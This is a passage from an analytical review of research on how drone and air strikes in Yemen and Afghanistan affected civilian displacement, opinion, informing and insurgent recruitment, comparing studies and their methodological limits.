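An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The effect of drone strikes on civilian communication* (Christia, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2021), looked only at phone traffic. It used software that flags unusual calling patterns and found significant but localised spikes in calls after drone strikes.

The later research also traced who called whom. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative article, the number of calls within 15 miles of a strike doubled in the first hour. About 84,000 people who had not been near a strike received a call within 80 minutes from someone who had. They then made more calls, so the news probably reached many people who had heard no explosion.

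The Yemeni phone records show that news of strikes travelled fast, but more calls do not necessarily mean more fear. The callers could have been frightened, angry, pleased or checking on relatives. Shapiro made a related point with Afghan phone data from December 2011, when a suicide bomber attacked Shia worshippers in Kabul and, three days later, the national football team beat Nepal to reach a regional final. He presented the match as another kind of event that could change how much people phone each other.

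### Did drones disrupt life more than other attacks?

Bertolotti and colleagues argue that drone strikes displaced more people than other violence in Yemen. They compare the strikes with five events: a factory explosion and the bombing of the presidential palace in 2011, and two bombings and a gun attack on the national police academy in 2012. They chose events that were unexpected, confined to one place and unusually deadly.

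| | 74 drone strikes, average | Five other events |
|---|---|---|
| Extra movement on the day | 6.47 km | 0.4 to 7.5 km |
| The same, as a percentage | 24% | 8% to 84% |
| Usual daily movement, implied by the two rows above | about 27 km | about 5 to 9 km |
| Exposed people who left | 5.3% | 1.7%, on average |
| Still away after a month | about 1.2% | none |

In three of the five events, movement rose by a larger percentage than after a drone strike, so the first two rows do not show that drones were worse. The argument depends instead on how many people left and how long they stayed away.

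The difference on those measures is large, even though choosing unusually deadly events should have made the difference harder to find. But the third row suggests that the two groups lived very differently. People near drone strikes normally covered three to five times as much ground in a day as those near the other events. They may have lived in the countryside, where towers are far apart and people travel further, while the palace and the police academy were in the capital. People who often travel long distances may find it easier to leave and may have relatives elsewhere to stay with. Some of those near the strikes may also have been passing through.

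Drone strikes also tended to come in series, with more than one a week in 2012. People who lived near a strike had good reason to expect another, while people who lived near a factory explosion usually did not. This could help explain why drones displaced more people, but it would apply to any repeated attack. The comparison shows that drone strikes displaced more people than their small warheads would suggest. Five events in different kinds of places are not enough to show that drones are worse than other weapons.

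The article also notes that the share of people who left was close to the 6 percent that another study found after the 2010 Haiti earthquake. Only the percentages are similar, since the earthquake killed at least 100,000 people and half of those who left after a drone strike were home within five days.

### Why people left

Bertolotti and colleagues offer two explanations, both consistent with the phone data. One is the anticipatory effect, in which civilians leave because they expect another strike and cannot tell where it will fall. The other is that Yemenis had come to see drones as a specifically American weapon, partly through militant propaganda, and so reacted more strongly to them than to other attacks.

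They are also consistent with reasons that have little to do with drones, all of which would look the same in the data. Some people may have gone to a hospital or a funeral, or left because the army was advancing. Others may have feared AQAP, which has killed people it accused of spying for the Yemeni and US governments.

The records also don't show what people thought. A family that fled may have blamed the Americans, blamed AQAP for hiding next door, or welcomed the strike but left to avoid the next one. People who stayed may have been angrier than those who left.

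*The Human Cost of Remote Warfare in Yemen*, published by E-International Relations, draws on interviews with 49 people, most of them from Marib, a province east of the capital. It argues that casualty counts miss the harm that living under drones does to livelihoods, schooling and mental health. Phone records also miss most of that harm, so finding out how drones affected people who stayed requires interviewing them.

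### What Yemenis say about the strikes

The most direct study of opinion is *Droned Out?* (2021), an article in *Middle East Policy* based on 63 in-depth interviews with Yemenis. The interviewees had very negative views of drone strikes, mainly because the strikes killed bystanders and violated Yemen's sovereignty. Some believed that US policy was creating new insurgents and destabilising the government. But a substantial share thought the United States could help Yemen fight terrorism in other ways.

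Sixty-three interviews are too few to estimate what share of Yemenis held any of these views, but they are more useful for showing why people objected. Even people close to the violence could be wrong about why others join armed groups, so the interviewees' belief that strikes create insurgents doesn't prove it.

The polls covered far more people, but their questions were less relevant. In the last poll of Yemen by Arab Barometer, a regional survey project, 93 percent said American foreign policy was bad for the country, and 84 percent called attacks on the United States a "logical consequence" of its actions in the region. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article dates the poll to 2018 and suggests that the 36 drone strikes that year may have contributed to these attitudes.

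Neither question mentioned drones, however. The United States was also arming the Saudi-led coalition that had been bombing Yemen since 2015, which gave Yemenis reason to dislike American policy even if they had never heard of a drone strike.

Robinson, Frier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 1,200 adults in May 2016 for *What Factors Cause Individuals to Reject Violent Extremism in Yemen?*, a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. They covered the capital and six of Yemen's provinces, picked districts at random within each province, and interviewed people in one urban and two rural areas in most of them. They could not reach some parts of the country because of fighting. The sample was also unusually well educated: 66 percent had at least finished primary school, compared with 23 percent of Yemenis in the 2004 census.

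Neither of the study's two main measures was about drones. One was whether people would support a friend who went abroad to fight foreigners occupying Muslim lands, and only a quarter said they would not. The other was whether they or people close to them would take part in violent protests, which 91 percent said was unlikely.

Respondents also considered attacks on Yemeni civilians more justifiable than attacks on foreigners inside Yemen. Robinson and colleagues conclude that people saw the civil war as a local conflict and that al-Qaeda's calls to attack foreign targets had less influence on them.

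This is weak evidence against the idea that years of American strikes had made Yemenis want revenge on foreigners in general. It is weak because the question about foreigners included aid workers, and someone who wanted American pilots shot down could still object to killing an aid worker.

The survey found no simple link between suffering violence and supporting it. People whose friends had been assaulted by security forces were more open to violent protest but also more likely to oppose going abroad to fight. Assaults on the respondents themselves or their families made no clear difference to either view. If drone strikes affect bystanders in the same way, surviving one would not reliably make someone more violent. However, an assault by a policeman and a missile from an unseen aircraft may be too different to compare.

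### Deaths in six strikes

Human Rights Watch's *Between a Drone and Al-Qaeda* (2013) shows how strikes could turn particular communities against the United States. A researcher and two consultants interviewed more than 90 people, including witnesses, relatives of the dead and Yemeni officials. They found Yemeni interviewees through non-governmental organisations and through lawyers for victims or suspects. For security reasons, they visited only two of the six strike sites.

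The investigation found that the six attacks killed 82 people, at least 57 of them civilians.

| Attack | Weapon | Killed | Civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Majalah, December 2009 | Cruise missiles with cluster munitions | 55 | 41 |
| Khashamir, August 2012 | Drone | 5 | 2 |
| Sarar, September 2012 | Drones or crewed aircraft | 12 | 12 |
| Beit al-Ahmar, November 2012 | Drone | 2 | 0 |
| Al-Masnaah, January 2013 | Drone | 4 | 2 |
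| Wessab, April 2013 | Drone | 4 | 0 |

The total of 57 civilian deaths is a poor measure of the harm drones do, because cruise missiles caused 41 of them and an attack that may have come from crewed aircraft caused another 12. The four attacks that definitely came from drones killed 15 people, four of them civilians. Investigators also chose these cases because they raised legal concerns, so they are weak evidence about the average strike.

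Even so, a strike that killed very few civilians could do a lot of political damage. In Khashamir, a village in the south-east, a strike killed Salim bin Ali Jaber, a cleric who had long preached against AQAP. After he denounced the group in a sermon, three of its alleged members demanded to see him. He met them behind the mosque and brought his cousin, a village policeman, for protection. The drone strike killed all five. A casualty count would include the two civilian deaths, but not the fact that the village had lost a prominent opponent of AQAP and one of its few policemen. When villagers see pictures of the bodies, "they think of America", a relative told Human Rights Watch.

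How officials treated the families afterwards also affected opinion. After the Sarar attack, the Yemeni government admitted a mistake but at first gave the families only money for burials and 100 Kalashnikov rifles. It paid compensation nine months later, after human rights groups had raised the case with the United States. In al-Masnaah, a strike killed two AQAP suspects and the two cousins they had hired to drive them. The interior minister wrote to the cousins' families to clear the cousins of any link to the suspects, but the families said they received no compensation.

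As in Waziristan, strikes made people suspect informers. After a drone killed an army officer accused of leading a local AQAP group in Beit al-Ahmar, AQAP released a video in which an eight-year-old boy "confessed" that military officers had told him to plant a tracking device on the man.

Human Rights Watch says that the civilian deaths and the lack of compensation angered many Yemenis, "doubtless to the benefit of AQAP". Its interviews and its reports of protests and roadblocks are evidence of the anger, but it did not measure support for AQAP, so the benefit to the group is an assumption. Open Society Foundations' *The Human Cost of Secret U.S. Drone Strikes in Yemen* has the same limitation. It investigated nine strikes from 2012 to 2014 through 96 interviews, many with survivors and eyewitnesses, which are good evidence of the harm but not of national opinion.

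### Tribes that oppose AQAP

In *Foe Not Friend*, Al-Dawsari (2018) argues that some American and Yemeni officials are largely wrong to say that AQAP survives because tribes shelter it. Nadwa Al-Dawsari, a Yemeni researcher who had worked with the tribes for over a decade, interviewed tribal leaders, other tribespeople, activists, journalists and officials from six provinces between 2012 and 2018. Most spoke anonymously, some of them over Skype or WhatsApp.

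Al-Dawsari accepts that some tribesmen have joined AQAP but says they did so against the wishes of their tribes. AQAP wants to replace tribal custom with its own version of Islamic law, which would leave tribal leaders with little authority. The group seized territory only where tribes were weak. Elsewhere, tribes tried to negotiate its departure and used force only as a last resort, because a fight with AQAP could start a feud between families.

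Tribes want AQAP gone partly because its presence attracts airstrikes. This fits the force theory of counterinsurgency. But Al-Dawsari also finds that strikes that killed civilians and disrupted daily life made people deeply angry at the Yemeni and US governments, and that AQAP exploited this anger to build support. A tribe can therefore push AQAP out to avoid being bombed and still refuse to help the government that approved the bombing.

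Al-Dawsari's account depends heavily on people who had reason to play down tribal links to AQAP. A tribal leader who told a researcher publishing in Washington that he had sheltered the group might have put himself at risk of a strike. The interviews are more convincing on resentment of the strikes, which other researchers also found. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organisation, reports similar anger from fieldwork in mountain villages in al-Bayda province, where US forces carried out a ground raid in 2017. It argues that the strikes and the raid killed individual militants but strengthened AQAP as a whole.

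The Houthis, a rebel movement from the far north, seized the capital in 2014 and then much of the country. In *Our Common Enemy* (2018), Al-Dawsari reports that some tribes in al-Bayda saw the Houthis as a bigger threat than al-Qaeda. Some tribesmen fought them alongside AQAP. Al-Dawsari describes this as a wartime tactic, not a sign that the tribesmen shared AQAP's beliefs. An American analyst watching from above could easily have mistaken them for AQAP members.

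### The strikes of 2025

The United States struck Yemen much more heavily in 2025, and this time the main target was the Houthis. Arab Barometer has not been able to survey Yemen since before those strikes, so its results cannot show whether opinion changed.

The earlier research may also not apply well to these strikes. AQAP was a small group that most tribes wanted gone, whereas the Houthis have governed most of Yemen's population for years. People under Houthi rule may be afraid to tell an interviewer that they welcome a strike, just as people in Waziristan were afraid of the Taliban. In places such as al-Bayda, where tribes had fought the Houthis, some people may have welcomed the strikes. Others may have reacted as the families in Khashamir did, particularly where the strikes killed civilians.

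## How did air attacks affect Afghan civilians' support and cooperation?

Most research on Afghanistan cannot separate the effects of drones from those of other weapons. The largest study of air attacks pools drones with crewed aircraft, and the best survey covers every kind of harm by international troops, including property damage. The survey found that Afghan men who reported harm from the NATO-led force, ISAF, supported it less and the Taliban more. The air study found that insurgents attacked more often around villages that aircraft had struck, but researchers disagree about whether civilian deaths caused the extra attacks.

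Air strikes caused much of the harm that pro-government forces did to civilians in the early years. Action on Armed Violence's *Air Power in Afghanistan* (2014) reports that they killed 552 civilians in 2008, or 64 percent of all civilian deaths caused by those forces. By the first seven months of 2014, the share had fallen to 9 percent. Surveys about harm from ISAF therefore partly reflect the effects of air strikes, but it is not known to what extent.

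### How an endorsement experiment works

In 2011, Afghan villagers had good reason not to tell interviewers what they thought of the Taliban. Interviews usually took place in front of other people, and in many villages the Taliban had agreed to let the interviewers in. An endorsement experiment avoids this problem by asking about something much less dangerous, such as prison reform, and varying who is said to have proposed it.

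Suppose 300 men, randomly split into three groups of 100, rate a plan to reform the prisons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first group hears the plan with no sponsor and gives it an average of 3.2. The second hears that foreign forces proposed it and gives it 2.8, and the third hears that the Taliban proposed it and gives it 3.4. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other ways, so naming foreign forces lowered the average rating by 0.4 points and naming the Taliban raised it by 0.2. Each man heard only one version, so his rating doesn't reveal his opinion of either side.

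To see whether harm matters, researchers compare the effect of the name among men who suffered harm and men who did not. If half of each group had suffered harm from ISAF, the invented results might look like this:

| | Plan with no sponsor | Plan from foreign forces | Effect of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men not harmed by ISAF | 3.2 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| Men harmed by ISAF | 3.2 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

Here, harm by ISAF is associated with a further drop of 0.4 in support for the foreign forces. The version each man heard was assigned at random, but whether ISAF had harmed him was not. The method therefore measures support well but does not prove that harm changed it.

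### Harm by ISAF and harm by the Taliban

Lyall, Blair and Imai (2013), in *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime*, used this method in 204 villages in Helmand, Khost, Kunar, Logar and Uruzgan, five mostly Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest. An Afghan firm interviewed 2,754 men in January and February 2011. It did not interview women because doing so in these areas was too difficult. ISAF rated only three of the 21 districts surveyed as under the control of the government or friendly local forces. An earlier version of the paper, Lyall, Imai and Blair (2011), describes the fieldwork in detail.

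The researchers needed policies that both sides had publicly backed, and they found four: prison reform, elections for district councils, reform of the election commission and a stronger anti-corruption office. They also asked each man whether he or his family had suffered injury or property damage in the past year, and who had caused it. Thirty-seven percent reported harm from ISAF and 33 percent from the Taliban.

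Men who reported harm from ISAF supported it less and the Taliban more. Men who reported harm from the Taliban supported the Taliban only slightly less and did not support ISAF more. Harm by ISAF raised support for the Taliban by 0.42 standard deviations more than harm by the Taliban raised support for ISAF. A standard deviation is the typical spread of opinion among respondents. The estimate is uncertain, with a range of 0.03 to 0.81, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

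Lyall and colleagues explain the result by bias between groups. People tend to excuse harm by their own side as the result of circumstances, but take harm by outsiders as proof of the outsiders' character. The interviewers also asked how often each side took care to avoid hurting civilians, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (always). ISAF scored 0.56 and the Taliban scored 1.92, although the Taliban had killed an estimated 2,080 civilians in 2010 and ISAF had killed an estimated 440.

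The same bias makes the main result harder to interpret. ISAF attributed 89 percent of the incidents that killed or wounded civilians in 2010 to the Taliban, yet slightly more men reported harm from ISAF than from the Taliban. Property damage, which ISAF's records left out, explains some of the gap. But some villagers probably also blamed ISAF for Taliban roadside bombs, reasoning that the bombs would not have been there without foreign patrols to hit. If men who already favoured the Taliban were more likely to do this, then support for the Taliban led to reports of ISAF harm as well as resulting from such harm.

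The number of attacks near a village had no consistent relationship with opinion there, and neither did ISAF's count of civilian casualties. Lyall and colleagues take this to mean that what happens to a man's own family matters more than what happens nearby. It could also mean that some of the reported harm reflected loyalty. But reported harm from ISAF was associated with a much larger rise in support for the Taliban among Pashtuns whose tribes had not sided with the group, which complaints from committed Taliban supporters can't easily explain.

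ISAF may have repaired some of the damage. Its units sometimes visited people they had harmed and made a single payment, typically about $2,500. Among men who had received such a visit, the shift towards the Taliban almost disappeared. In a later summary, Lyall, Blair and Imai called this evidence "suggestive" and said the help restored much, but not all, of the lost support.

The caution is justified because ISAF approached only 16 percent of the men who said it had harmed them, while the Taliban approached over 60 percent of the men they had harmed. ISAF units were also less likely to return to villages where they expected to be shot at, so the men they paid may already have been easier to win over. Other researchers have since tested aid to victims of war more directly.

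### Attacks after air strikes

Jason Lyall also studied air power on its own in his working paper *Bombing to Lose?*, which uses declassified US Air Force records of nearly 23,000 air operations in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2011. Some were air strikes, and others were "shows of force", in which an aircraft flies low to frighten fighters but drops no bombs.

Lyall matched each targeted village with similar places that had not been targeted, then compared the number of insurgent attacks afterward. Insurgent attacks rose in the targeted villages relative to the others, and the difference lasted at least 90 days. The increase was about the same whether or not the strike had killed civilians, and insurgent attacks also rose after shows of force.

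Revenge by grieving relatives can't easily explain that pattern, since a low pass kills nobody. Lyall argues that insurgents are defending their reputation. People in a contested village obey the Taliban, pay it taxes and keep quiet about it partly because they expect it to stay. An air strike, or even a jet flying low overhead, suggests that the other side is stronger. On this account, local commanders respond with an ambush or a roadside bomb to show the village, as much as ISAF, that they haven't been beaten.

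The extra attacks after air strikes are evidence against the force theory of counterinsurgency, which predicts less violence after a strike, at least over three months and close to the target. They also offer little support for the hearts-and-minds theory, because sparing civilians would not have prevented them.

However, the reputation explanation is inferred from the timing and location of attacks, and other explanations also fit. Aircraft often supported troops already moving into an area. If ISAF started an offensive, a village would see both more air strikes and more fighting over the next three months, even if the strikes had no effect. Matching villages on past violence cannot fully remove this problem, because data on past violence don't show a planned offensive. Insurgent attacks could also increase because troops patrolled more after a strike, which would give insurgents more targets.

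The evidence also doesn't rule out civilian anger as a cause of insurgent attacks. A bomb that kills nobody can still destroy a house, and a low-flying aircraft can terrify a family. Records of civilian deaths are also incomplete, so some strikes that Lyall counted as harmless may have killed people, which would make the effects of deadly and harmless strikes look more alike than they were. Lyall's findings are strong evidence against the claim that insurgents retaliate only when civilians die, but weaker evidence about the insurgents' motives.

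### Why another study found that civilian deaths mattered

Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, reached a different conclusion. They used ISAF's records of 4,077 civilians killed or wounded between January 2009 and March 2010, along with nearly 25,000 reports of combat. Insurgents caused over 86 percent of the casualties.

The researchers compared districts with similar recent violence and ethnic make-up in the same part of the year, and looked at what followed when ISAF hurt more civilians in one than in another. This method assumes that such differences in casualties are due to chance. Two similar firefights in similar districts may hurt nobody or ten people, depending on who is in the next room. The data support this assumption. A district's identity, the month and recent violence explained 63 percent of the variation in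 attacks, but only about 3 percent of the variation in casualties caused by ISAF.

They set out four ways in which harm by ISAF could change the level of violence, each with a different expected pattern:

| Explanation | What should follow harm by ISAF |
|---|---|
| Revenge: relatives and neighbours join the fight | A lasting rise in attacks, in the same district |
| Propaganda: news of the deaths angers people elsewhere | A lasting rise that spreads to other districts |
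| Information: civilians stop reporting insurgents | A quick rise that soon fades |
| Capacity: ISAF took the risk because it was after an important target | A quick fall that soon fades |

Attacks rose slowly, peaked about 14 weeks after the incident and stayed high for months. The increase was concentrated in Pashtun areas and did not spread to neighbouring districts. Casualties caused by insurgents had no clear effect on attacks. Condra and colleagues concluded that revenge was the best explanation, though they inferred this from when and where attacks occurred, without interviewing attackers.

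The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. For a typical incident, in which ISAF killed or wounded two civilians, the figure is one extra attack over six weeks in the paper's abstract and conclusion, but six in its introduction. The main estimate is 0.03 extra attacks per casualty, with both measured per 1,000 people, which implies well under one extra attack for two casualties. A separate analysis without matching found a lasting increase only in roadside bombs, not in attacks as a whole.

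The test for propaganda is also weaker than it looks because it compares districts with one another. If a notorious air strike led to attacks all over Afghanistan, districts near and far would change together, and the comparison would miss the effect. The American bombing of the village of Granai in May 2009, which killed dozens of civilians, might have had this effect.

Both studies found more insurgent attacks after violence by international forces, but they disagree about the role of civilian deaths, partly because they made different comparisons. Lyall compared air strikes that killed civilians with air strikes that did not. Condra and colleagues compared districts according to how many civilians ISAF had hurt by any means, including gunfire, artillery and road accidents.

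Condra and colleagues may have attributed to civilian deaths some of the effect of the ISAF operations that caused them. They matched districts on their history of violence, but not on whether ISAF had just carried out an operation there. If ISAF bombed a house, killing a Taliban fighter and two of his neighbours, and the Taliban ambushed a patrol a month later, Condra and colleagues would count the ambush as an attack that followed civilian deaths. Lyall would count it as an attack that followed a bombing, and in his data similar attacks also follow bombings that kill no civilians.

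Road accidents could help show whether revenge or the Taliban's reputation better explains the rise in violence. They caused over 16 percent of the casualties among women and children for which ISAF was responsible, but they were not attacks. If violence also rose after these accidents, revenge would be the better explanation. The published analysis does not examine them separately.

The two studies may also be describing different events. Condra and colleagues say that air strikes caused only about 6 percent of casualties, while Action on Armed Violence says they caused 61 percent of the deaths from pro-government forces in 2009. The first figure includes the wounded and comes from ISAF units' own reports, and the second covers only deaths. Those differences may not be enough to explain the gap, and ISAF's records may have missed many people killed by air strikes.

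Lyall's work is the better guide to what happened after air strikes, whether or not the 6 percent figure is right. If it is right, the study by Condra and colleagues mostly measures harm by ground troops. Both findings could be true, because villagers might avenge a cousin shot at a checkpoint while insurgents respond to air strikes for other reasons. If the figure is wrong, the study misses many of the deaths it was meant to measure.

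### Did civilians stop informing?

None of these studies measured whether Afghans stopped reporting insurgents, the outcome that matters most under the information theory. The most direct evidence concerns harm by insurgents, not air attacks. In *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, Wright, Condra and colleagues used declassified military records and found that Afghans gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents had harmed civilians. To test whether the harm caused the increase, they used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects informing only by changing how much harm insurgents do.

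This can be reconciled with the survey in the Pashtun provinces, where harm by the Taliban won ISAF no extra support. A man can dislike foreign troops and still want them to remove the commander who killed his brother. The survey measured average opinion across thousands of men, whereas one angry neighbour is enough to report a weapons store. It also covered only the Taliban's heartland, where informing was especially dangerous. Given Wright and colleagues' result, ISAF's poor standing should not be taken as proof that nobody would help it.

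The nearest substitute for Afghan evidence on the effect of harm by the government's side comes from Iraq. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro analysed weekly counts of tips to the US-led coalition from 13 provinces over 60 weeks, from June 2007 to July 2008. Tips fell after the coalition killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. This pattern, in which civilians punished whichever side had hurt them, is close to what the information theory predicts.

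Attacks in Iraq followed a similar pattern. Condra and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them showing that, in an average Sunni district, a typical incident in which the coalition killed two civilians led to about 0.6 extra attacks over the next week. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks on the coalition fell. Both changes came within a week, which fits a change in how many tips civilians gave the coalition better than a change in recruitment, because new fighters take time to join a unit.

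Afghans may well have responded differently from Iraqis. Much of the Iraq war took place in towns, where more people could see what insurgents were doing and more troops were nearby to act on a tip, while Afghan insurgents fought mainly in the countryside. Only 48 percent of the men in the 2011 survey had a mobile phone, and the Taliban made phone companies switch off their towers at night, partly to stop people informing. An air strike could not reduce tips from villagers who already had no way to call them in. Condra and colleagues found no quick rise in insurgent attacks in Afghanistan after ISAF harmed civilians, which suggests that lost tips mattered less there than in Iraq.

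The Iraqi data on tips also cover the response to civilian deaths of every kind, not just those from air strikes. They support the general claim that killing civilians reduces the information a government receives, but they do not show how much information the United States lost in Afghanistan because of drones, or whether the drones' own cameras made up for the loss.

### The looser rules of 2017

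Well before most of this research appeared, ISAF's commanders had come to believe that civilian deaths were losing them the war. Shortland's *Recounting the Dead* quotes General Stanley McChrystal's warning of defeat "if we don't stop killing civilians". McChrystal took command in 2009 and restricted air strikes on houses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Holding Fire Over Afghanistan*, American air commander Steven Kwast said that Afghans would come to trust air power only if the coalition used it when there was no other way to protect civilians.

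The United States loosened its restrictions on air strikes in 2017. Under the earlier rules, American aircraft could generally attack Taliban fighters only when the fighters were close to Afghan or American-advised troops. Defence Secretary James Mattis told Congress that October that he had removed this requirement, so aircraft could strike fighters who were not threatening anybody at the time.

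In *Afghanistan's Rising Civilian Death Toll Due to Airstrikes, 2017-2020*, Crawford (2020) calculates that US-led air strikes killed 330 percent more civilians in 2019 than in 2016. Crawford attributes the increase to the relaxed rules and says that each side was escalating to gain an advantage in the talks between the United States and the Taliban. During the later talks between the Afghan government and the Taliban, the Afghan air force also killed more civilians than ever before.

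If the survey results from 2011 still applied, the new rules should have pushed more Pashtun villagers towards the Taliban. But by 2017 ISAF no longer existed, most foreign troops had left and Afghan soldiers did most of the fighting on the ground. Villagers may have blamed the Afghan government, the American government or both. The Taliban's victory in August 2021 does not show whom they blamed, because the American withdrawal and the collapse of the Afghan army would have helped the Taliban whatever villagers thought about air strikes.

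### The Kabul strike of August 2021

The mistaken strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was the last American drone strike before the withdrawal. Three days earlier, an Islamic State suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, and the military expected another attack. Drone operators followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because its driver had stopped at a suspected safe house. They saw men loading the car with containers that they thought were explosives. When the driver pulled into a courtyard, the crew fired a Hellfire missile.

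The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The New York Times used security camera footage and interviews with his colleagues to show that he had spent the day driving them around the city, and that the containers probably held water for his home. The other nine people killed were his relatives. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had at first called the attack a "righteous strike".

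An Air Force review blamed mistakes that included confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. The review found no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody but promised payments to the family.

The strike that killed Ahmadi shows what information an attacker loses without local help. His colleagues knew what he was doing that day, but the crew, despite hours of video, had no troops nearby and no reliable way to ask anyone who the driver was. A single strike cannot show how Afghan opinion changed, and the Taliban already controlled Kabul by then.

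## Do drone strikes bring armed groups new recruits?

Drone strikes have probably brought armed groups some recruits, but nobody has shown how many, or that they outnumber the fighters the strikes kill. There is good evidence that strikes make people angry, but less that angry people come to sympathise with militants. Almost no research has followed individuals from a strike into an armed group.

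### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about recruitment usually combine four claims:

1. Strikes anger people.
2. Some of those people come to sympathise with militants.
3. Some of the sympathisers join.
4. The people who join because of strikes outnumber the members killed by strikes.

The word "blowback" can refer to either of the last two. Butt notes that it originally meant any unintended consequence of a secret operation, while Shah implicitly counts only a net increase in militants. If a campaign killed 300 fighters and drove 100 men to join, Butt would call that blowback and Shah would not.

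Surveys and interviews in Pakistan and Yemen support the first claim, although many Yemenis were hostile to the United States before regular strikes began. Brookings' *Is the U.S. drone program in Yemen working?* cites a 2007 poll in which 73.5 percent of Yemenis said American involvement in the region justified attacks on Americans everywhere. The only known US drone strike in Yemen by then had taken place five years earlier.

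Harm from military force, or anger about it, has been linked to support for armed groups in some places but not others. In Afghanistan, Pashtun men who reported harm from the NATO-led force, ISAF, were more supportive of the Taliban, though that harm came from all kinds of weapons, not just drones. In Pakistan, two-thirds of people disapproved of drone strikes in 2014, but only 8 percent had a favourable view of the Taliban.

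Anger can also help an armed group even if it doesn't make people actively sympathize with the group. The Brookings commentary argues that strikes broaden "the social space in which al-Qaida can function". For example, a villager who would never join AQAP might stop objecting when its members rent a house nearby.

### The case that strikes recruit

In a 2009 New York Times article, *Death From Above, Outrage Down Below*, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum called for a moratorium on drone strikes in Pakistan. Kilcullen had advised General Petraeus on counterinsurgency in Iraq, and Exum was a former US Army officer. They accepted that the strikes killed important leaders and disrupted militant networks without American deaths, but thought the harm outweighed these benefits.

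The Immanent Frame's *Drones in Pakistan* (2009) quotes one of their reasons, which was that the strikes had given Pakistani civilians a siege mentality. They compared this to Somalia in 2005 and 2006, where they said public anger at similar strikes had strengthened the Islamists.

Kilcullen and Exum also cited reports that strikes in Pakistan had killed about 14 terrorist leaders and some 700 civilians in three years, and concluded that 50 civilians had died for every militant. That ratio is wrong even if the figures are right, because it leaves out every militant who wasn't a leader. They conceded that the real numbers were probably less bad, but argued that each dead civilian still meant an alienated family and more recruits for a movement that had grown as the strikes increased.

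Tahir and Ahmad point out that this argument requires only that people join faster than the United States can kill them, and a few hundred recruits could be enough.

The evidence that strikes caused the growth is weak. The Pakistani Taliban formed in December 2007, after only about ten strikes in three and a half years, so the movement was already large enough to organise before the campaign became intense. A senior Pakistani police officer told Shah that "militancy generated drone strikes", not the reverse. Later strikes could still have helped the movement grow, but the correlation between the two doesn't show that they did.

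Gregory Johnsen, a Yemen scholar then at Princeton University, made a more detailed argument about AQAP, starting with the American cruise missile attack on al-Majalah on 17 December 2009. The attack killed 41 civilians in a Bedouin camp, 21 of them children. The Yemeni government said its own aircraft had bombed a training camp. According to Human Rights Watch, AQAP members appeared at a protest rally there four days later, and one of them, carrying a rifle, told Yemeni soldiers that the group's quarrel was with America and its agents.

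In an essay for Big Think in late 2010, Johnsen wrote that AQAP had turned the air attacks into a "recruiting bonanza". For years the group had argued that Yemen was under Western attack, like Afghanistan and Iraq, and that Muslims therefore had a duty to defend the country. Few Yemenis had found this convincing, but American missiles made it more believable. The missiles at al-Majalah came from a navy ship, not a drone, but Johnsen expected drones to have the same effect.

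He later described a second way strikes could bring in recruits. In PBS NewsHour's *Yemen Scholar Says U.S. Drone Strikes May Boost Al-Qaida*, he said that the United States might kill a man for belonging to al-Qaeda while his neighbours defended him as a member of their tribe. Some then joined al-Qaeda to avenge him, though they did not share its beliefs. On this account, even a strike that killed only militants could produce recruits.

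The Washington Post similarly found in 2012 that the strikes were driving tribesmen to join AQAP, based on more than 20 interviews with tribal leaders, victims' relatives, activists and officials in four southern provinces (reported in Khan 2012, *Study Suggests Yemen Strikes Are Radicalizing Population*).

Hudson, Owens and Callen also predicted, partly from what had happened in Pakistan, that more strikes in Yemen would increase recruitment. But one of the five kinds of blowback they identified in Pakistan was deliberate retaliation, such as the 2009 bombing of a CIA base at Khost in Afghanistan. People who were already militants can carry out an attack like that, so it isn't evidence of recruitment.

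### What propaganda can prove

AQAP thought the strikes helped its message. In 2013 it wrote in its English-language magazine, *Inspire*, that the missiles "kill civilians more than mujahideen". Ibrahim al-Rubaish (2014), a senior AQAP cleric, wrote in the same magazine that Obama thought he was killing al-Qaeda but was "actually building an army".

Al-Qaeda's wider propaganda changed as well. Marina Powers compared how often the group made each of 26 accusations against the United States before and during the drone strikes. Vague complaints about American meddling and immorality gave way to more specific ones about cowardly, illegal attacks and the indiscriminate killing of civilians.

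Propaganda shows which arguments a group expects to work, but not whether they persuaded anybody to join. Al-Rubaish was also at risk from the strikes, one of which killed him in 2015, so he had an obvious interest in persuading Americans that they were backfiring. *Inspire* is weak evidence about recruitment inside Yemen because AQAP wrote it mainly for English-speaking Muslims abroad. The group's Arabic videos and magazines are more relevant, but they don't show whether its arguments brought in recruits either.

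### Did AQAP grow because of strikes or because the state collapsed?

Johnsen's argument depends heavily on AQAP's growth, so the timing of that growth matters. *Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP)* (Knoll, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, gives estimates that run later than Johnsen's.

| Date | Estimated members | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2009 | 200–300 | Johnsen |
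| Before the uprising of 2011 | A few hundred | Knoll |
| Mid-2012 | More than 1,000 | John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser |
| 2013 | More than 1,000 | Johnsen, to Human Rights Watch |
| 2013 | More than "a few thousand" | US State Department, according to Johnsen |
| 2014 | About 1,000 | Knoll |
| 2015 | Up to 4,000 | Knoll |

These figures are rough guesses, and the two for 2013 can't both be right. The later ones may also count a wider group of people, because Knoll's figures for 2014 and 2015 include members of Ansar al-Sharia, an offshoot that AQAP set up in 2011 to fight the Yemeni government and run captured towns.

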